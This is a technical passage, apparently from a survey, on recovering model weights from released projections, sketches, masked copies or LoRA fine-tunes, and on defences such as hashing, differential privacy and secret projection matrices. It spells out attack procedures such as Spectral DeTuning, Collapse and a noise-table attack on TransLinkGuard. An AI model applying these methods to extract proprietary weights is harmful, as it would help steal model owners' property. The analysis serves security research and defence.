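Compressed sensing recovers a list of numbers from a few weighted sums if most of the numbers are zero. A standard method is to choose, from the lists that fit those weighted sums, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The change in the three-weight example was (0, 0, 0.1), and every list that fits has the form (t, t, 0.1 − t). The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which gives the true change. Minimising the sum of squares had spread the change over all three entries.

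Recovering a list of p numbers, of which k are nonzero, takes on the order of k log(p/k) random sums. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) cites this as an established result. It holds even when the observer doesn't know which entries are zero. The constant factor depends on the recovery method. With a constant of 1 and natural logarithms, 512 sums are enough to recover a column of 4,096 weights if no more than about 157 of them (4 per cent) are nonzero.

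Trained weights are nowhere near this sparse. Ordinary training sets almost no weights to exactly zero, and an owner who set half of them to zero would still have 2,048 nonzero weights in each column, 13 times too many. The changes from fine-tuning are not usually sparse either. *What Broke & Why* describes the change from reinforcement learning as tiny shifts spread widely across the weights. Some researchers had thought that it changes only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights, which would still be too many.

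Some owners make sparse changes on purpose. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* introduces SpaRTA, a method that trains a small random selection of the weights and freezes the rest. When SpaRTA trained 0.05 per cent of Mistral 7B's weights, the model classified film reviews with 97.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.4 per cent after full fine-tuning.

At that density, a column of 4,096 weights has about two changed entries on average, and columns with more than a dozen are extremely rare. By the same formula, even a dozen changes would need only about 70 sums. An observer with the public checkpoint and a 512-row projection could therefore almost certainly recover all of these changes with standard software, even though a one-sided sketch like this would protect an unknown matrix very well. SpaRTA also trains the whole final classification layer, which the observer would have to obtain some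 other way.

### Quantized weights

If each weight can take only a limited number of values, a single weighted sum can be enough to identify a whole column. Suppose the observer knows that the three weights are each −1, 2 or 3, and M is the single row (1, 0.1, 0.01). The column (2, −1, 3) gives 2 − 0.1 + 0.03 = 1.93. All 27 possible columns give different sums, so the observer can work out the column from the sum. With the earlier two-row M, the observer could identify only 21 of the 27.

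This row was a deliberate choice, but almost any random row works in principle. Two different columns w and w′ give the same sum only if the row is at right angles to w − w′. If the entries come from a continuous distribution, the probability of this is zero. There are finitely many pairs of columns, so the probability that any pair gives the same sum is also zero.

Computers store all weights with finite precision, so every model is quantized in this sense. A bfloat16 weight has at most 65,536 possible values. Only finitely many stored matrices can fit a projection, although infinitely many matrices of real numbers can. The computer must also round the released sums, which protects the owner.

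A column of 4,096 four-bit weights contains up to 16,384 bits. A sketch that stores 512 numbers of 32 bits each per column also has 16,384 bits, which would be just enough to identify the column if every bit were useful. With 16-bit numbers, the sketch has half as many bits, so many different columns must have the same sketch.

Not all of the bits in a sketch carry useful information. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets its scale, and 23 for its digits. Sums of many terms roughly follow a bell curve, so their exponents take only a few common values and carry about 2.5 bits of information. That leaves about 26.5 useful bits per number, or 13,600 per column of a 512-row sketch. The weights also carry less information than their storage suggests. If they follow a bell curve rounded to 16 evenly spaced values, they carry about 3.6 bits each, or 14,800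 per column. A sketch with 512 rows therefore falls slightly short, and one with 560 or more might be enough.

The gap is much wider for ordinary 16-bit weights. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) estimates that each carries 10 to 12 bits of information, because their exponents also cluster. At 12 bits per weight, a column has about 49,000 bits, so each of the 512 sums would need 96 useful bits to identify it.

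A sketch needs enough bits to identify the column, but having enough bits doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a sketch that repeated the same sum 512 times would have enough bits but reveal only one number's worth of information. Even when a sketch does identify the column, the observer might not be able to work out the column from it.

### A unique answer can be too hard to find

Finding the column by trying every possibility is infeasible because 4,096 four-bit weights have 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations, a number with more than 4,900 digits.

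Gamarnik and colleagues give a much faster method, based on lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some fixed vectors, like the points of a grid. They build one in which the secret column corresponds to an unusually short vector. A wrong column doesn't match the released sums, and the construction multiplies the mismatch by a huge factor, which makes the corresponding vector long. The LLL algorithm then returns a vector that may not be the shortest but is at most 2^(D/2) times as long, where D is the lattice's dimension. If the vectors for wrong answers all exceed that limit, LLL must find the right one.

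Making the wrong answers long enough takes very precise sums. If p is the number of weights, n the number of sums and b the bits needed for the size of a weight, the guarantee requires slightly more than

(p + 2n)² / 2n + (2 + p/n)b

bits after the binary point in each sum. With p = 4,096, n = 512 and b = 3, this is about 25,600 bits. With a single sum, it is about 8.4 million bits, or roughly a megabyte for one number.

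Counting bits suggested that about 32 per sum could be enough to determine the answer, but LLL is guaranteed to find it only with about 800 times that precision. Gamarnik and colleagues prove that this gap closes when each weight has more than p digits, but four-bit weights have far fewer. A sketch stored in 32-bit numbers is therefore far too imprecise for the guarantee to apply.

This doesn't prove that recovery is hard. LLL usually finds much shorter vectors than its guarantee requires, and other algorithms may do better. In the 1970s, cryptographers built encryption systems on the similar problem of finding which numbers from a known list add up to a given total. That problem is hard in the worst case, but by the mid-1980s researchers had found fast methods that solved many of the instances that arose in practice.

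Who chooses M also matters. Gamarnik and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that efficiently recovers lists with a limited set of values from relatively few sums, but it requires a specially structured M rather than one with independent random entries. An observer who could choose M might pick such a structure, or use rows like (1, 0.1, 0.01) to read off several weights at a time. Talaria's operator should therefore check that the software in the client's virtual machine draws M_pub at random.

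### Combining a checkpoint with quantization

Some combinations of priors are much more powerful than any of the priors alone. Suppose an owner takes a public checkpoint, trains it with reinforcement learning and rounds the resulting weights to four bits. The observer has the checkpoint at full precision, knows the rounding grid and receives a one-sided sketch of the rounded weights.

If no weight moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation, as in *What Broke & Why*, few can have been rounded to a different value. On the best evenly spaced grid for a bell curve, neighbouring values are about a third of a standard deviation apart. About 6 per cent of the public weights, or about 245 in a column of 4,096, lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. The observer can see which ones they are, and each can move only to the value on the other side of its boundary.

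The observer can therefore round the public column, subtract its sketch from the private sketch, and solve for 245 unknowns. With 512 equations, ordinary least squares is enough, so the observer doesn't need to search 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations. This would recover the owner's exact four-bit weights, even though the projection leaves 3,584 free dimensions per column to an observer with no prior.

This calculation relies on the owner rounding each weight to the nearest value on the same grid the observer uses for the checkpoint. A finer grid, larger changes or a rounding method that adjusts some weights to offset rounding errors in others would increase the number of unknowns, possibly beyond the number of rows. The LoRA and sparse-training cases also depend on how the owner made the model.

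None of the work described here shows any of these recoveries working on a deployed language model. Tropp and colleagues and Gamarnik and colleagues study matrices and lists of numbers in general, and Huang and colleagues aimed their three attacks at prompts and responses. Testing the four-bit case would require only an open checkpoint, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, and a random M.

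## Whether several views add up to the full weights

An observer with no useful prior knowledge can still recover the weights by collecting more views. Suppose an operator releases a 512-row sketch of a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows, and later releases seven more, each made with its own random M. The observer can stack the eight M matrices into one with 4,096 rows, and stack the eight sketches in the same order. The stacked M is square and almost certainly invertible, so multiplying its inverse by the stacked sketches gives W.

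In the three-weight example, the observer had a + c = 5 and b + c = 2. A second sketch with the row (1, 1, 0) adds a + b = 1, and only the true column, (2, −1, 3), satisfies all three equations. A second sketch with the row (1, −1, 0) would have added nothing, because that row is the first row of M minus the second, and the observer could already work out that a − b = 3. A second sketch made with the same M also adds nothing, because it repeats equations the observer already has.

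Rounding makes the last step less accurate in practice than in exact algebra. A square random matrix shrinks a few directions almost to zero, and inverting it magnifies any rounding errors along them. If the operator stores the sketches in bfloat16, eight of them would typically recover W with an error of about 20 per cent. A ninth sketch would cut the error to less than half a per cent.

The sketches don't have to come from exactly the same weights either. Suppose an owner keeps training a model, so that each version differs from the average version by 1 per cent, and draws a new M for every release. Nine releases would let an observer recover the average version to within about 3 per cent. Using the same M every time would prevent this, because every sketch would leave the same directions unknown.

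Huang and colleagues therefore allow only one fixed sketch of each matrix in Talaria. But the protocol has the client's virtual machine (CVM) draw M_pub, and their speed tests had up to 32 clients at once. If every client's CVM drew its own M_pub, the operator would hand out 32 independent sketches. Nine clients who extracted and pooled their sketches could then solve for W, and one client who set up nine sessions could do the same. The rule works only if the operator makes every CVM use the same M_pub.

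### Inputs and outputs are projections too

An observer who knows an input x and the true output xW has a one-row sketch of W, made by multiplying W by x. The two-by-two matrix from earlier turns (1, 2) into (5, −2) and (1, 1) into (4, −1). Subtracting the second pair from the first shows that it turns (0, 1) into (1, −1), which is the second row of W. Subtracting that row from (4, −1) gives the first row, (3, 0). In general, d pairs with linearly independent inputs determine a matrix with d rows.

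A running model produces one such pair per token for every weight matrix. Most matrices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model take 4,096 inputs, and the largest number is 14,336, so about 11,000 words of text would supply enough pairs for all of them. If the inputs to a matrix had no component in some direction, W would remain unknown along it, but this would matter little to a thief if real inputs don't use that direction either.

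Because of such pairs, Talaria's null-space proof has to assume that the CVM is isolated, however small the sketch is. To support that assumption, the operator checks a hash of the CVM's software and settings. Huang and colleagues also want that software to have no debugging hooks, no general linear algebra tools, and no interface that a client could use to probe the stored sketch.

They exclude physical and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from traces such as memory traffic. This exclusion is standard, but it matters a lot here because published attacks of this kind have extracted model weights by causing memory faults or monitoring the traffic between chips. Zhou and colleagues list several, though they also exclude such attacks.

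A host can be in a similar position. In several schemes it has access to a layer's true input X, while XW stays inside the TEE. But Zhou and colleagues also describe recent systems as sending the comparison between tokens to the GPU. If a system sent the queries and keys unmasked, the host would have both X and XW for the matrices that produced them, and could solve for those matrices without attacking the mask.

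### Several fine-tunes of one secret model

Sometimes each view is a complete working model. A company might keep a base model secret because it has had no safety training, and publish several versions fine-tuned with LoRA. Each published matrix is then the base matrix plus a different low-rank change. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues showed how to recover the base from such a collection, using a method they named Spectral DeTuning:

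1. Average the published matrices to get a first estimate of the base.
2. Subtract the estimate from each published matrix and keep only the r largest pieces of the singular value decomposition. This estimates that version's change.
3. Subtract each version's estimated change from its published matrix and average the results. This is the new estimate of the base.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

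Steps 2 and 3 each have an exact formula, so the attacker needs no training data and never has to run the model. The method converges better if it starts with r = 1 and doubles r whenever progress stalls.

The attacker can infer the LoRA ranks from the ranks of the differences between versions. Horwitz and colleagues did this correctly in every one of hundreds of combinations. The attacker can also detect a version with a different ancestor, because its difference from the others has full rank.

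They tested the method on an image classifier (ViT), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public marketplace. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into a typical error per weight.

| Base model | Versions used | LoRA rank | Error of one published version | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
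| ViT | 5 | 16 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | 0.0003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on conversations | 12 | 64 | 0.00005 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences | 8 | 64 | 0.00001 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs, and the recovered model's answers closely matched those of the original base model. The published versions' weights were already very close to the base weights, so this is another case where two models behave differently despite a tiny difference in their weights.

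In exact arithmetic, three versions should usually be enough to recover the full weights. Suppose each version's change has rank one, so it moves every column along a single direction. The difference between versions 1 and 2 contains the directions of changes 1 and 2, and the difference between versions 1 and 3 contains the directions of changes 1 and 3. Only the direction of change 1 is in both, so the attacker can identify it. The same reasoning on the rows, and on the other versions, gives the rest of each change.

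Spectral DeTuning doesn't use this shortcut and needs more views. With five ViT versions of rank 32, its typical error was still about 0.004, so it had recovered almost nothing. The five versions should have contained enough information to recover the weights, which suggests that the algorithm caused the failure. A better algorithm might need fewer versions than the table shows.

Horwitz and colleagues could measure the errors because the base models in these tests were all public. At the time, they knew of no company that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of one secret base model, and of no defence. They suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of versions.

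*LoREnc* (2026) has since proposed encrypting base models and LoRA adapters with low-rank keys. Random keys, and keys computed from the adapter alone, did not stop Spectral DeTuning. LoREnc's keys account for the base model's spectrum, and the attack's error stayed high even with many adapters. The scheme added only 0.4 per cent to the arithmetic in Stable Diffusion's main network. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) used the weights of fine-tuned image generators to estimate how much data they were fine-tuned on.

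### Changing the keys gives the host more views

A host that runs masked weights for long enough may also collect several views of them. In many schemes, the TEE changes its keys every few rounds so that an attacker can't accumulate observations under one key, but each change gives the host a new masked copy of the same matrix.

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, combines these copies. They show that seven published schemes use only four kinds of transformation: shuffling the columns, scaling them, adding a low-rank mask, and adding a sparse mask, which changes a small fraction of the weights by secret amounts. Applying these repeatedly, in any order, gives the same result as applying each of them once:

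(W + S + L)DΠ

Here S is the sparse mask, L the low-rank mask, D the scaling and Π the shuffle. An attack on this form therefore applies to every combination of these. In the main tests, S stayed fixed while the TEE changed L, D and Π.

The attacker first has to match the columns of one copy to those of another. Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two copies. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 masked columns have rank 36, because there are 32 private directions and two mask directions from each copy. If one private column differs, the rank is 37. The attacker swaps columns until the rank falls to 36, then finds the exact pairs by removing one column from each set at a time. The attacker then adds further columns one at a time until the whole matrix is matched.

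The attacker next removes the low-rank masks, using two separate groups of columns from two aligned copies. The groups have different private directions but the same mask directions, so the directions they share belong to the masks. Removing these leaves an exact projection of each private column, up to its scale. For a BERT matrix with masks of rank 2, the projection covers 764 of 768 dimensions.

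A second pair of copies has different masks, so it gives a projection with a different null space. Together, the two projections cover all 768 dimensions, as stacked sketches do. The attacker has to solve for only nine unknowns in each column, eight for the masks and one for the relative scale.

Up to this point the attack uses no public checkpoint. A host could therefore get W + S, with its columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales, for a model that a company trained from scratch. To finish the attack, Zhou and colleagues match the columns to a public checkpoint, estimate the scales, and replace the entries that the sparse mask seems to have changed. They then train the result on task examples amounting to at most 1 per cent of the original training set.

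The attack targeted BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on ten combinations of model and task. Against all four transformations together, the rebuilt models averaged 89.97 per cent accuracy. An attacker with the unmasked private weights got 91.11 per cent, and one with only the public checkpoint and the same examples got 62.51 per cent. Training directly from the masked weights gave about 40 per cent.

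Most of the attack's success came from the steps before the final training. In three runs on BERT, the attack aligned every column correctly and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97 per cent similarity. It also found more than 99 per cent of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can make a scheme weaker. The algebra supports this, but they report no experiment that varies the number of copies. The extra copies that come from changing keys may add little when the mask is small and the host has the right checkpoint, since ArrowRevelio needed only one ArrowCloak copy.

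Key changes should do the most harm when the masks are large. A single copy with a rank-256 mask exposes 512 of BERT's 768 directions, which were too few for Liu and colleagues to rebuild a good model. If the TEE then drew a new rank-256 mask, the second copy would expose a different 512 directions, and the two copies together could cover all 768. Collapse's method for finding the masks would not work at this rank, but ArrowRevelio can estimate the mask directions from one copy. This prediction is still untested, and Zhou and colleagues' BERT example uses masks of only rank 2.

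Changing the sparse mask too would not obviously help. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker could locate the masked entries by repeating the rank test on small random sets of rows, because a set that contains a masked entry gives a higher rank than a set without one. They have not tried this version of the attack.

### Noise from a small stored table

An observer can also combine views of the noise that protects a secret. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu attacked TransLinkGuard (TLG), which hides weights by shuffling them.

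The host has the rows of W, the last matrix in each feed-forward layer, in a secret order. The TEE must put the layer's input into the same order before the GPU can use it. The host could learn the order by comparing the input before and after reordering, so the TEE first adds a random noise vector m. It later subtracts mW from the GPU's output.

Calculating mW inside the TEE takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, or over two seconds per token, and the matrix needs about 224 megabytes of protected memory. A faster method is to store K noise vectors and their products with W, and build each m as a random combination of the noise vectors. With K = 10, this takes 0.23 milliseconds and 0.7 megabytes per layer, but every m then lies in the same ten-dimensional space.

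The attacker first sends the TEE an input of all zeros, so that the TEE returns only shuffled noise. Ten independent replies reveal the whole noise space. The attacker then sends an input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, removes the noise, and sees where the 1 went. Repeating this for every position reveals the complete order.

Suppose there are three positions and one noise vector, which is (1, 2, 2) after shuffling. The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and receives (3, 6, 7). Subtracting 3 × (1, 2, 2) leaves (0, 0, 1), and subtracting any other multiple of the noise vector would not leave one 1 and two 0s. The TEE must therefore move the first position to the third.

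The attack fails if the attacker has fewer than K noise samples and always works once the samples span the noise space. An attacker who doesn't know K can keep collecting samples until their rank stops growing. The same method finds the order the TEE uses for the layer's output, which lets the attacker recover the other matrices in the next layer.

| Model | Length of the secret order | Time per layer |
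|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3, 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

The time grows slightly faster than the square of the length. At this rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take three to four hours on one processor thread. The rebuilt model scored 82.34 per cent on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected model.

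This attack recovers the exact weights and needs no public checkpoint, so training a model from scratch does not protect against it. The attack requires a host that sends the TEE made-up inputs, whereas Talaria and Collapse both assume an observer that follows the protocol. A TEE could check for suspicious inputs and end the session, which would slow the attacker without removing the flaw. Saini and colleagues also ran the attack on a simulation of TLG. They added the stored table themselves because they think any practical version would need one.

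Their measurements support that view. Generating fresh noise for every input was 37 to 55 times slower than using the table. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.61.

The direct fix is for the TEE to use noise that can point in any direction, and to use it only once. Huang and colleagues require the same in their analysis of Talaria's prompts, though Talaria's own masks don't meet the requirement. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could calculate the products mW and send them to the TEE. The TEE would then depend on the network, and the traffic would be considerable. For the smallest Llama model, with 32-bit numbers, the products for this one matrix, summed over all layers, come to about half a megabyte per token.

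The server's messages would also need as much protection as the weights, since each noise vector and its product with W form an input-output pair. This repair therefore suits a TEE run on behalf of the model's owner, but it suits a CVM run on behalf of the client only if the client cannot read the CVM's memory.

### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues propose a different repair for masked weights. Collapse relies on each masked column containing only one private column, so their defence combines two private columns in every column the host sees. With the columns (3, 1) and (0, −1), the TEE might release (3, 1) + 3 × (0, −1) = (3, −2) and 2 × (3, 1) + 7 × (0, −1) = (6, −5). The TEE can undo this with little computation, since 7 × (3, −2) − 3 × (6, −5) gives back (3, 1). The defence also mixes the rows in the same way, changes the layer's input to match, and keeps the sparse and low-rank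 masks.

The older scheme GroupCover also mixes columns, but it groups them by the distances between columns. Zhou and colleagues point out that a public checkpoint could help an attacker guess those groups. Their own defence takes 903 milliseconds for one BERT block, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923.

The table gives the accuracy of an attacker's model in each case.

| Model and task | Public checkpoint only | Collapse against the four older transformations | Collapse against the new defence |
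|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 90.6% | 53.4% |
| BERT, MNLI | 45.8% | 83.7% | 35.9% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 58.2% | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.4% | 83.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.1% | 89.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.2% | 92.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.4% | 89.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.6% | 92.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.5% | 94.9% | 64.0% |

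On average, Collapse did no better against the new defence than an attacker who ignored the masked weights, with both at about 62 per cent. This average slightly overstates the defence's strength, because an attacker can always discard the masked weights and use the checkpoint. Choosing the better of the two for each row gives 65.6 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the smaller Qwen model, and some of it could be chance, since each baseline comes from a single training run.

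The larger problem is that Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new defence. Collapse looks for single columns, and the defence removes them, so the attack was bound to do poorly. They acknowledge this, claim no formal guarantee, and leave attacks on the mixing to future work.

The first layer looks like a good place to start an attack, because an attacker who controls the device can type the prompt and estimate the layer's input from the public checkpoint. Every number the TEE sends to the GPU is a combination of two numbers in that input. A BERT input has 768 numbers, which form fewer than 300,000 pairs, and a computer could quickly test them all against a prompt of a few hundred tokens. If that revealed how the TEE mixed the rows, the attacker could undo the mixing and look for pairs of public columns that explain each masked column.

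## Whether hashing, noise or secret keys make a release safe

A raw projection gives the observer exact linear equations about the weights, and prior knowledge or further projections can supply the rest of the information needed to recover them. The owner can try to keep the observer from getting exact equations by hashing the projection, adding noise to it or keeping the projection matrix M secret. An owner who has to hand over the weights themselves can mask them or withhold some of them.

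### Hashing the projection

A cryptographic hash turns any amount of data into a short string. Changing one bit of the data changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string. In Liu and Sharma's system, software on the developer's machine multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q, whose l columns are perpendicular and have length one. It then hashes each product WQ and combines the hashes into a single hash for the whole model. It does this before and after every training update.

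Hashing defeats the algebraic attacks because it removes the equations they rely on. The public checkpoint of the four-bit model left about 245 weights per column uncertain, few enough to solve for with a raw 512-row sketch. An observer with only a hash would have to guess them all correctly at once. A single column has 2²⁴⁵ possibilities, a 74-digit number, and the hash covers every column together.

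The paper is unclear about whether the public record contains only hashes. Liu and Sharma call the sketch "publicly-disclosed", and the record grows with model size, which a single hash per update would not explain. But their algorithm outputs only the combined hash, and the appendix listing each record's contents has no field for a raw projection. The verifier does take the Q matrices from the record, and these grow with the model's width, which may explain some of the record's growth.

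The experiments seem inconsistent with this design. In them, a change counts as detected if it moves the sketch by more than about one part in 100,000, and a hash cannot measure how far the sketch moved. These tests must have compared raw projections. Liu and Sharma also want the sketch to tolerate small rounding differences between machines, but those differences would change a hash. The record is specified to hold hashes, but an owner should check what the software actually writes before relying on the record for secrecy.

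The record discloses a few weights. The software reruns a random 1 per cent of updates and, for each one, publishes a single weight as the trainer recorded it and as the rerun produced it. It also publishes a fixed number of randomly chosen weights for every saved version of the model. A run of 100,000 updates would reveal about 1,000 weights from the reruns, each as it stood at one moment in training, which is a negligible leak for a model with 2 billion weights.

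Raw projections would reveal much more over a training run, because subtracting one from the next gives the exact change in the weights along l directions. Stacking them would still not give the observer W, because Q never changes. A fixed matrix therefore protects the weights better than Zhang and Wang's fresh matrices do, but it protects the updates less well, which matters if the updates contain information about private training data.

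### What the sketch can miss

A dishonest trainer could try to change the weights without changing the sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. If it altered only l weights in a row, the sketch would stay the same only if the l matching rows of Q, each multiplied by the change to its weight, added up to zero. This is impossible when those rows are linearly independent, as any l rows of a random Q almost certainly are.

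The three-weight example works the same way if (2, −1, 3) is a row and Q has the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The invisible changes are the nonzero multiples of (1, 1, −1). With l = 2, each one changes all three weights.

This makes cheating easier to catch by spot checks. If the trainer has tampered with every row, l is 512 and each row has 4,096 weights, then at least an eighth of the weights are wrong. Checking one weight at random has at least that chance of exposing the change. But the guarantee is very weak against narrow tampering. A change to a single row of a 2-billion-parameter model could involve only 513 weights, and a random check would find one of them about once in 4 million tries.

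Liu and Sharma also tried to change a 100-million-parameter model by moving its weights only in directions that Q maps to zero. They report that the sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots. In exact arithmetic it would have detected none, so the detections presumably came from rounding errors, which an honest trainer using different hardware would also produce.

With the system, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But a verifier needs the final weights to recompute the hash. Without them, the hash shows only that the developer committed to some set of weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the training was correct without revealing the weights, but Liu and Sharma cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model with just 10 million parameters.

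A hash that anyone can compute still fails the indistinguishability game. Liu and Sharma mix a secret value into their hashes, which would stop outsiders from testing candidate weights, but the verifier then also needs a way to use the secret.

### What differential privacy protects

Noise has the best-developed theory of these remedies. A randomised release A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs S and S′ and any set E of possible outputs,

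Pr(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε Pr(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any output is at most about 10.5 per cent more likely under one input than under its neighbour, so an observer learns very little about which of the two inputs the owner had.

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on which tables count as neighbours. In a table of personal data, neighbours usually differ in one person's record, so the guarantee protects each person while letting outsiders learn about the population. If the table is W, neighbours differ in one weight or one row. But the owner of a model wants to protect all the rows together, and the guarantee weakens as more of them change. An ε of 0.1 for one row becomes about 410 for 4,096 rows. The limit on the ratio of probabilities then has 178 digits, which is too high to protect the weights.

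Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, worked out how much noise a projection needs when the observer knows the projection matrix. They had in mind a company that wants outsiders to compare its users without learning any private attribute. An earlier scheme had relied on the random projection alone, and other researchers had broken it. Kenthapadi and colleagues add independent bell-curve noise to every projected number, with a standard deviation of at least

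w √(2(ln(1/(2δ)) + ε)) / ε

where w is the most that changing one entry of the table can move its sketch. For entries of 0 or 1 and the usual scaling, w is about 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise must be about 4.9.

The same formula applies to weights. Suppose the weights typically have a magnitude of 0.02 and the owner limits them to between −0.05 and 0.05. Then w is about 0.1 and the noise is about 0.5. If the sketch compresses every 4,096 weights into 512 numbers, those numbers typically have a magnitude of 0.057 before the owner adds noise. The noise needed to hide one weight is therefore nearly nine times as large as the numbers in the sketch.

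This suits a verifier quite well. An observer with no prior knowledge could recover only about 0.2 per cent of the matrix's squared norm, compared with 12.5 per cent from the noiseless sketch. But a verifier who has a candidate W can compare all 2.1 million numbers, and a correct match would stand out from the noise by more than 100 standard deviations. Even a fine-tuned version that differed by 4.4 per cent would be about seven standard deviations away. The owner must release only one noisy sketch, because an observer could average several to reduce the noise.

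Hiding which model the owner has would take far more noise. Two unrelated 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of this kind are about 116 apart, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. With the same ε and δ, the noise would have to be about 10,000 times as large as the numbers in the sketch, so a verifier could no longer tell the models apart either.

### Keeping the projection matrix secret

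An owner who keeps the projection matrix M secret may not need to add noise. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2012) starts with a column of zeros and ones. The owner multiplies each entry by a secret random number from a bell curve with variance 1 and publishes the sum of the results. If the column contains 100 ones, the sum is a draw from a bell curve with variance 100. Changing one more zero to a one raises the variance to 101, and a single draw gives almost no evidence of the change.

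The argument fails if the column is all zeros. The total is then always zero, and after one change it almost never is, so the observer can detect the change with certainty. In a matrix, the same problem arises in any direction where the matrix is zero or very small. Blocki and colleagues therefore require every singular value to be large, and ensure this by altering the data in a publicly known way before projecting it.

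Weight matrices don't come close to meeting this condition. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it seems to require singular values of roughly 3 or more, even in the one-column example. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with weights of about 0.02 has singular values from about 0.0003 to about 2.6. The owner would have to raise nearly all of them above the current largest value, and the sketch would then mostly reflect that change instead of the original weights.

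Without this guarantee, a secret M still hides a lot. If its entries are independent draws from a bell curve, the distribution of MW depends only on WᵀW, the table of inner products between the columns of W. The observer can estimate this table from MW, and can estimate the columns' lengths about as accurately as with a public M. If M has 512 rows, the estimated cosines between unrelated columns are typically off by about 0.04.

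The table does not determine W, because rotating all the columns of W together leaves the table unchanged. For example, the columns (3, 1) and (0, −1) have an inner product of −1. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−1, 3) and (1, 0), which have the same lengths and the same inner product. An observer who collected many sketches, each made with a fresh secret M, could estimate the table more and more accurately but would never learn the rotation. If the M matrices were public, enough sketches would reveal W.

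A public checkpoint weakens this protection because fine-tuning barely rotates the columns, so the observer can get the approximate rotation from the checkpoint. For a square matrix, the table contains about half as many independent numbers as W, so an accurate table could supply about half the information about what fine-tuning changed.

M may not stay secret either. Kenthapadi and colleagues list several suitable kinds of projection matrix, including one whose entries are all the same size with random signs. An observer with public weights W₀ knows that MW is close to MW₀ and can estimate M by least squares. If W has many more columns than rows, the errors should usually be small enough for the observer to recover every sign correctly. The observer would then have both M and MW, as if the owner had never hidden M. Drawing the entries of M from a bell curve avoids this, because the observer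 can't round the estimates to a short list of possible values.

### Does LoRA's random projection make it private?

The same question has come up for LoRA, where the secret is the training data and the release is the fine-tuned weights. One version of LoRA draws its matrix A at random, freezes it and trains only B. The total change in the weights is proportional to GAᵀA, where G is the sum of the gradients, the corrections computed at each training step. AᵀA acts as a low-rank random projection.

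Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2026), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, argue that this makes the method private with no added noise. Their guarantee requires the owner to release only the final model, and it requires a quantity called Γ to exceed 1:

Γ = (ηβ/4) × bλ / (C²T((1 + ηβ)^T − 1))

Here b is the number of examples per step, T the number of steps, η the learning rate, β a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, C the largest gradient from one example, and λ a lower bound on the eigenvalues of GGᵀ.

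This condition requires very large batches. The gradients from T steps add up to a matrix of size at most TC, so if G has n rows, λ is at most T²C²/n. Also, (1 + ηβ)^T − 1 is at least Tηβ. Substituting both bounds gives Γ ≤ b/(4n). The matrices that Malekmohammadi and Farnadi fine-tuned in GPT-2 have 768 rows, so meeting the condition would take more than 3,072 examples per step. Their experiments used 8 or 16, so the guarantee does not cover any of the models they tested.

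Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026) prove in *LoRA and Privacy* that the general claim is false. They find a guarantee without noise when G is a single vector, as long as changing one training record barely changes its direction. When G is a matrix, some neighbouring datasets never produce the same output, so no ε gives a guarantee for any δ below 1.

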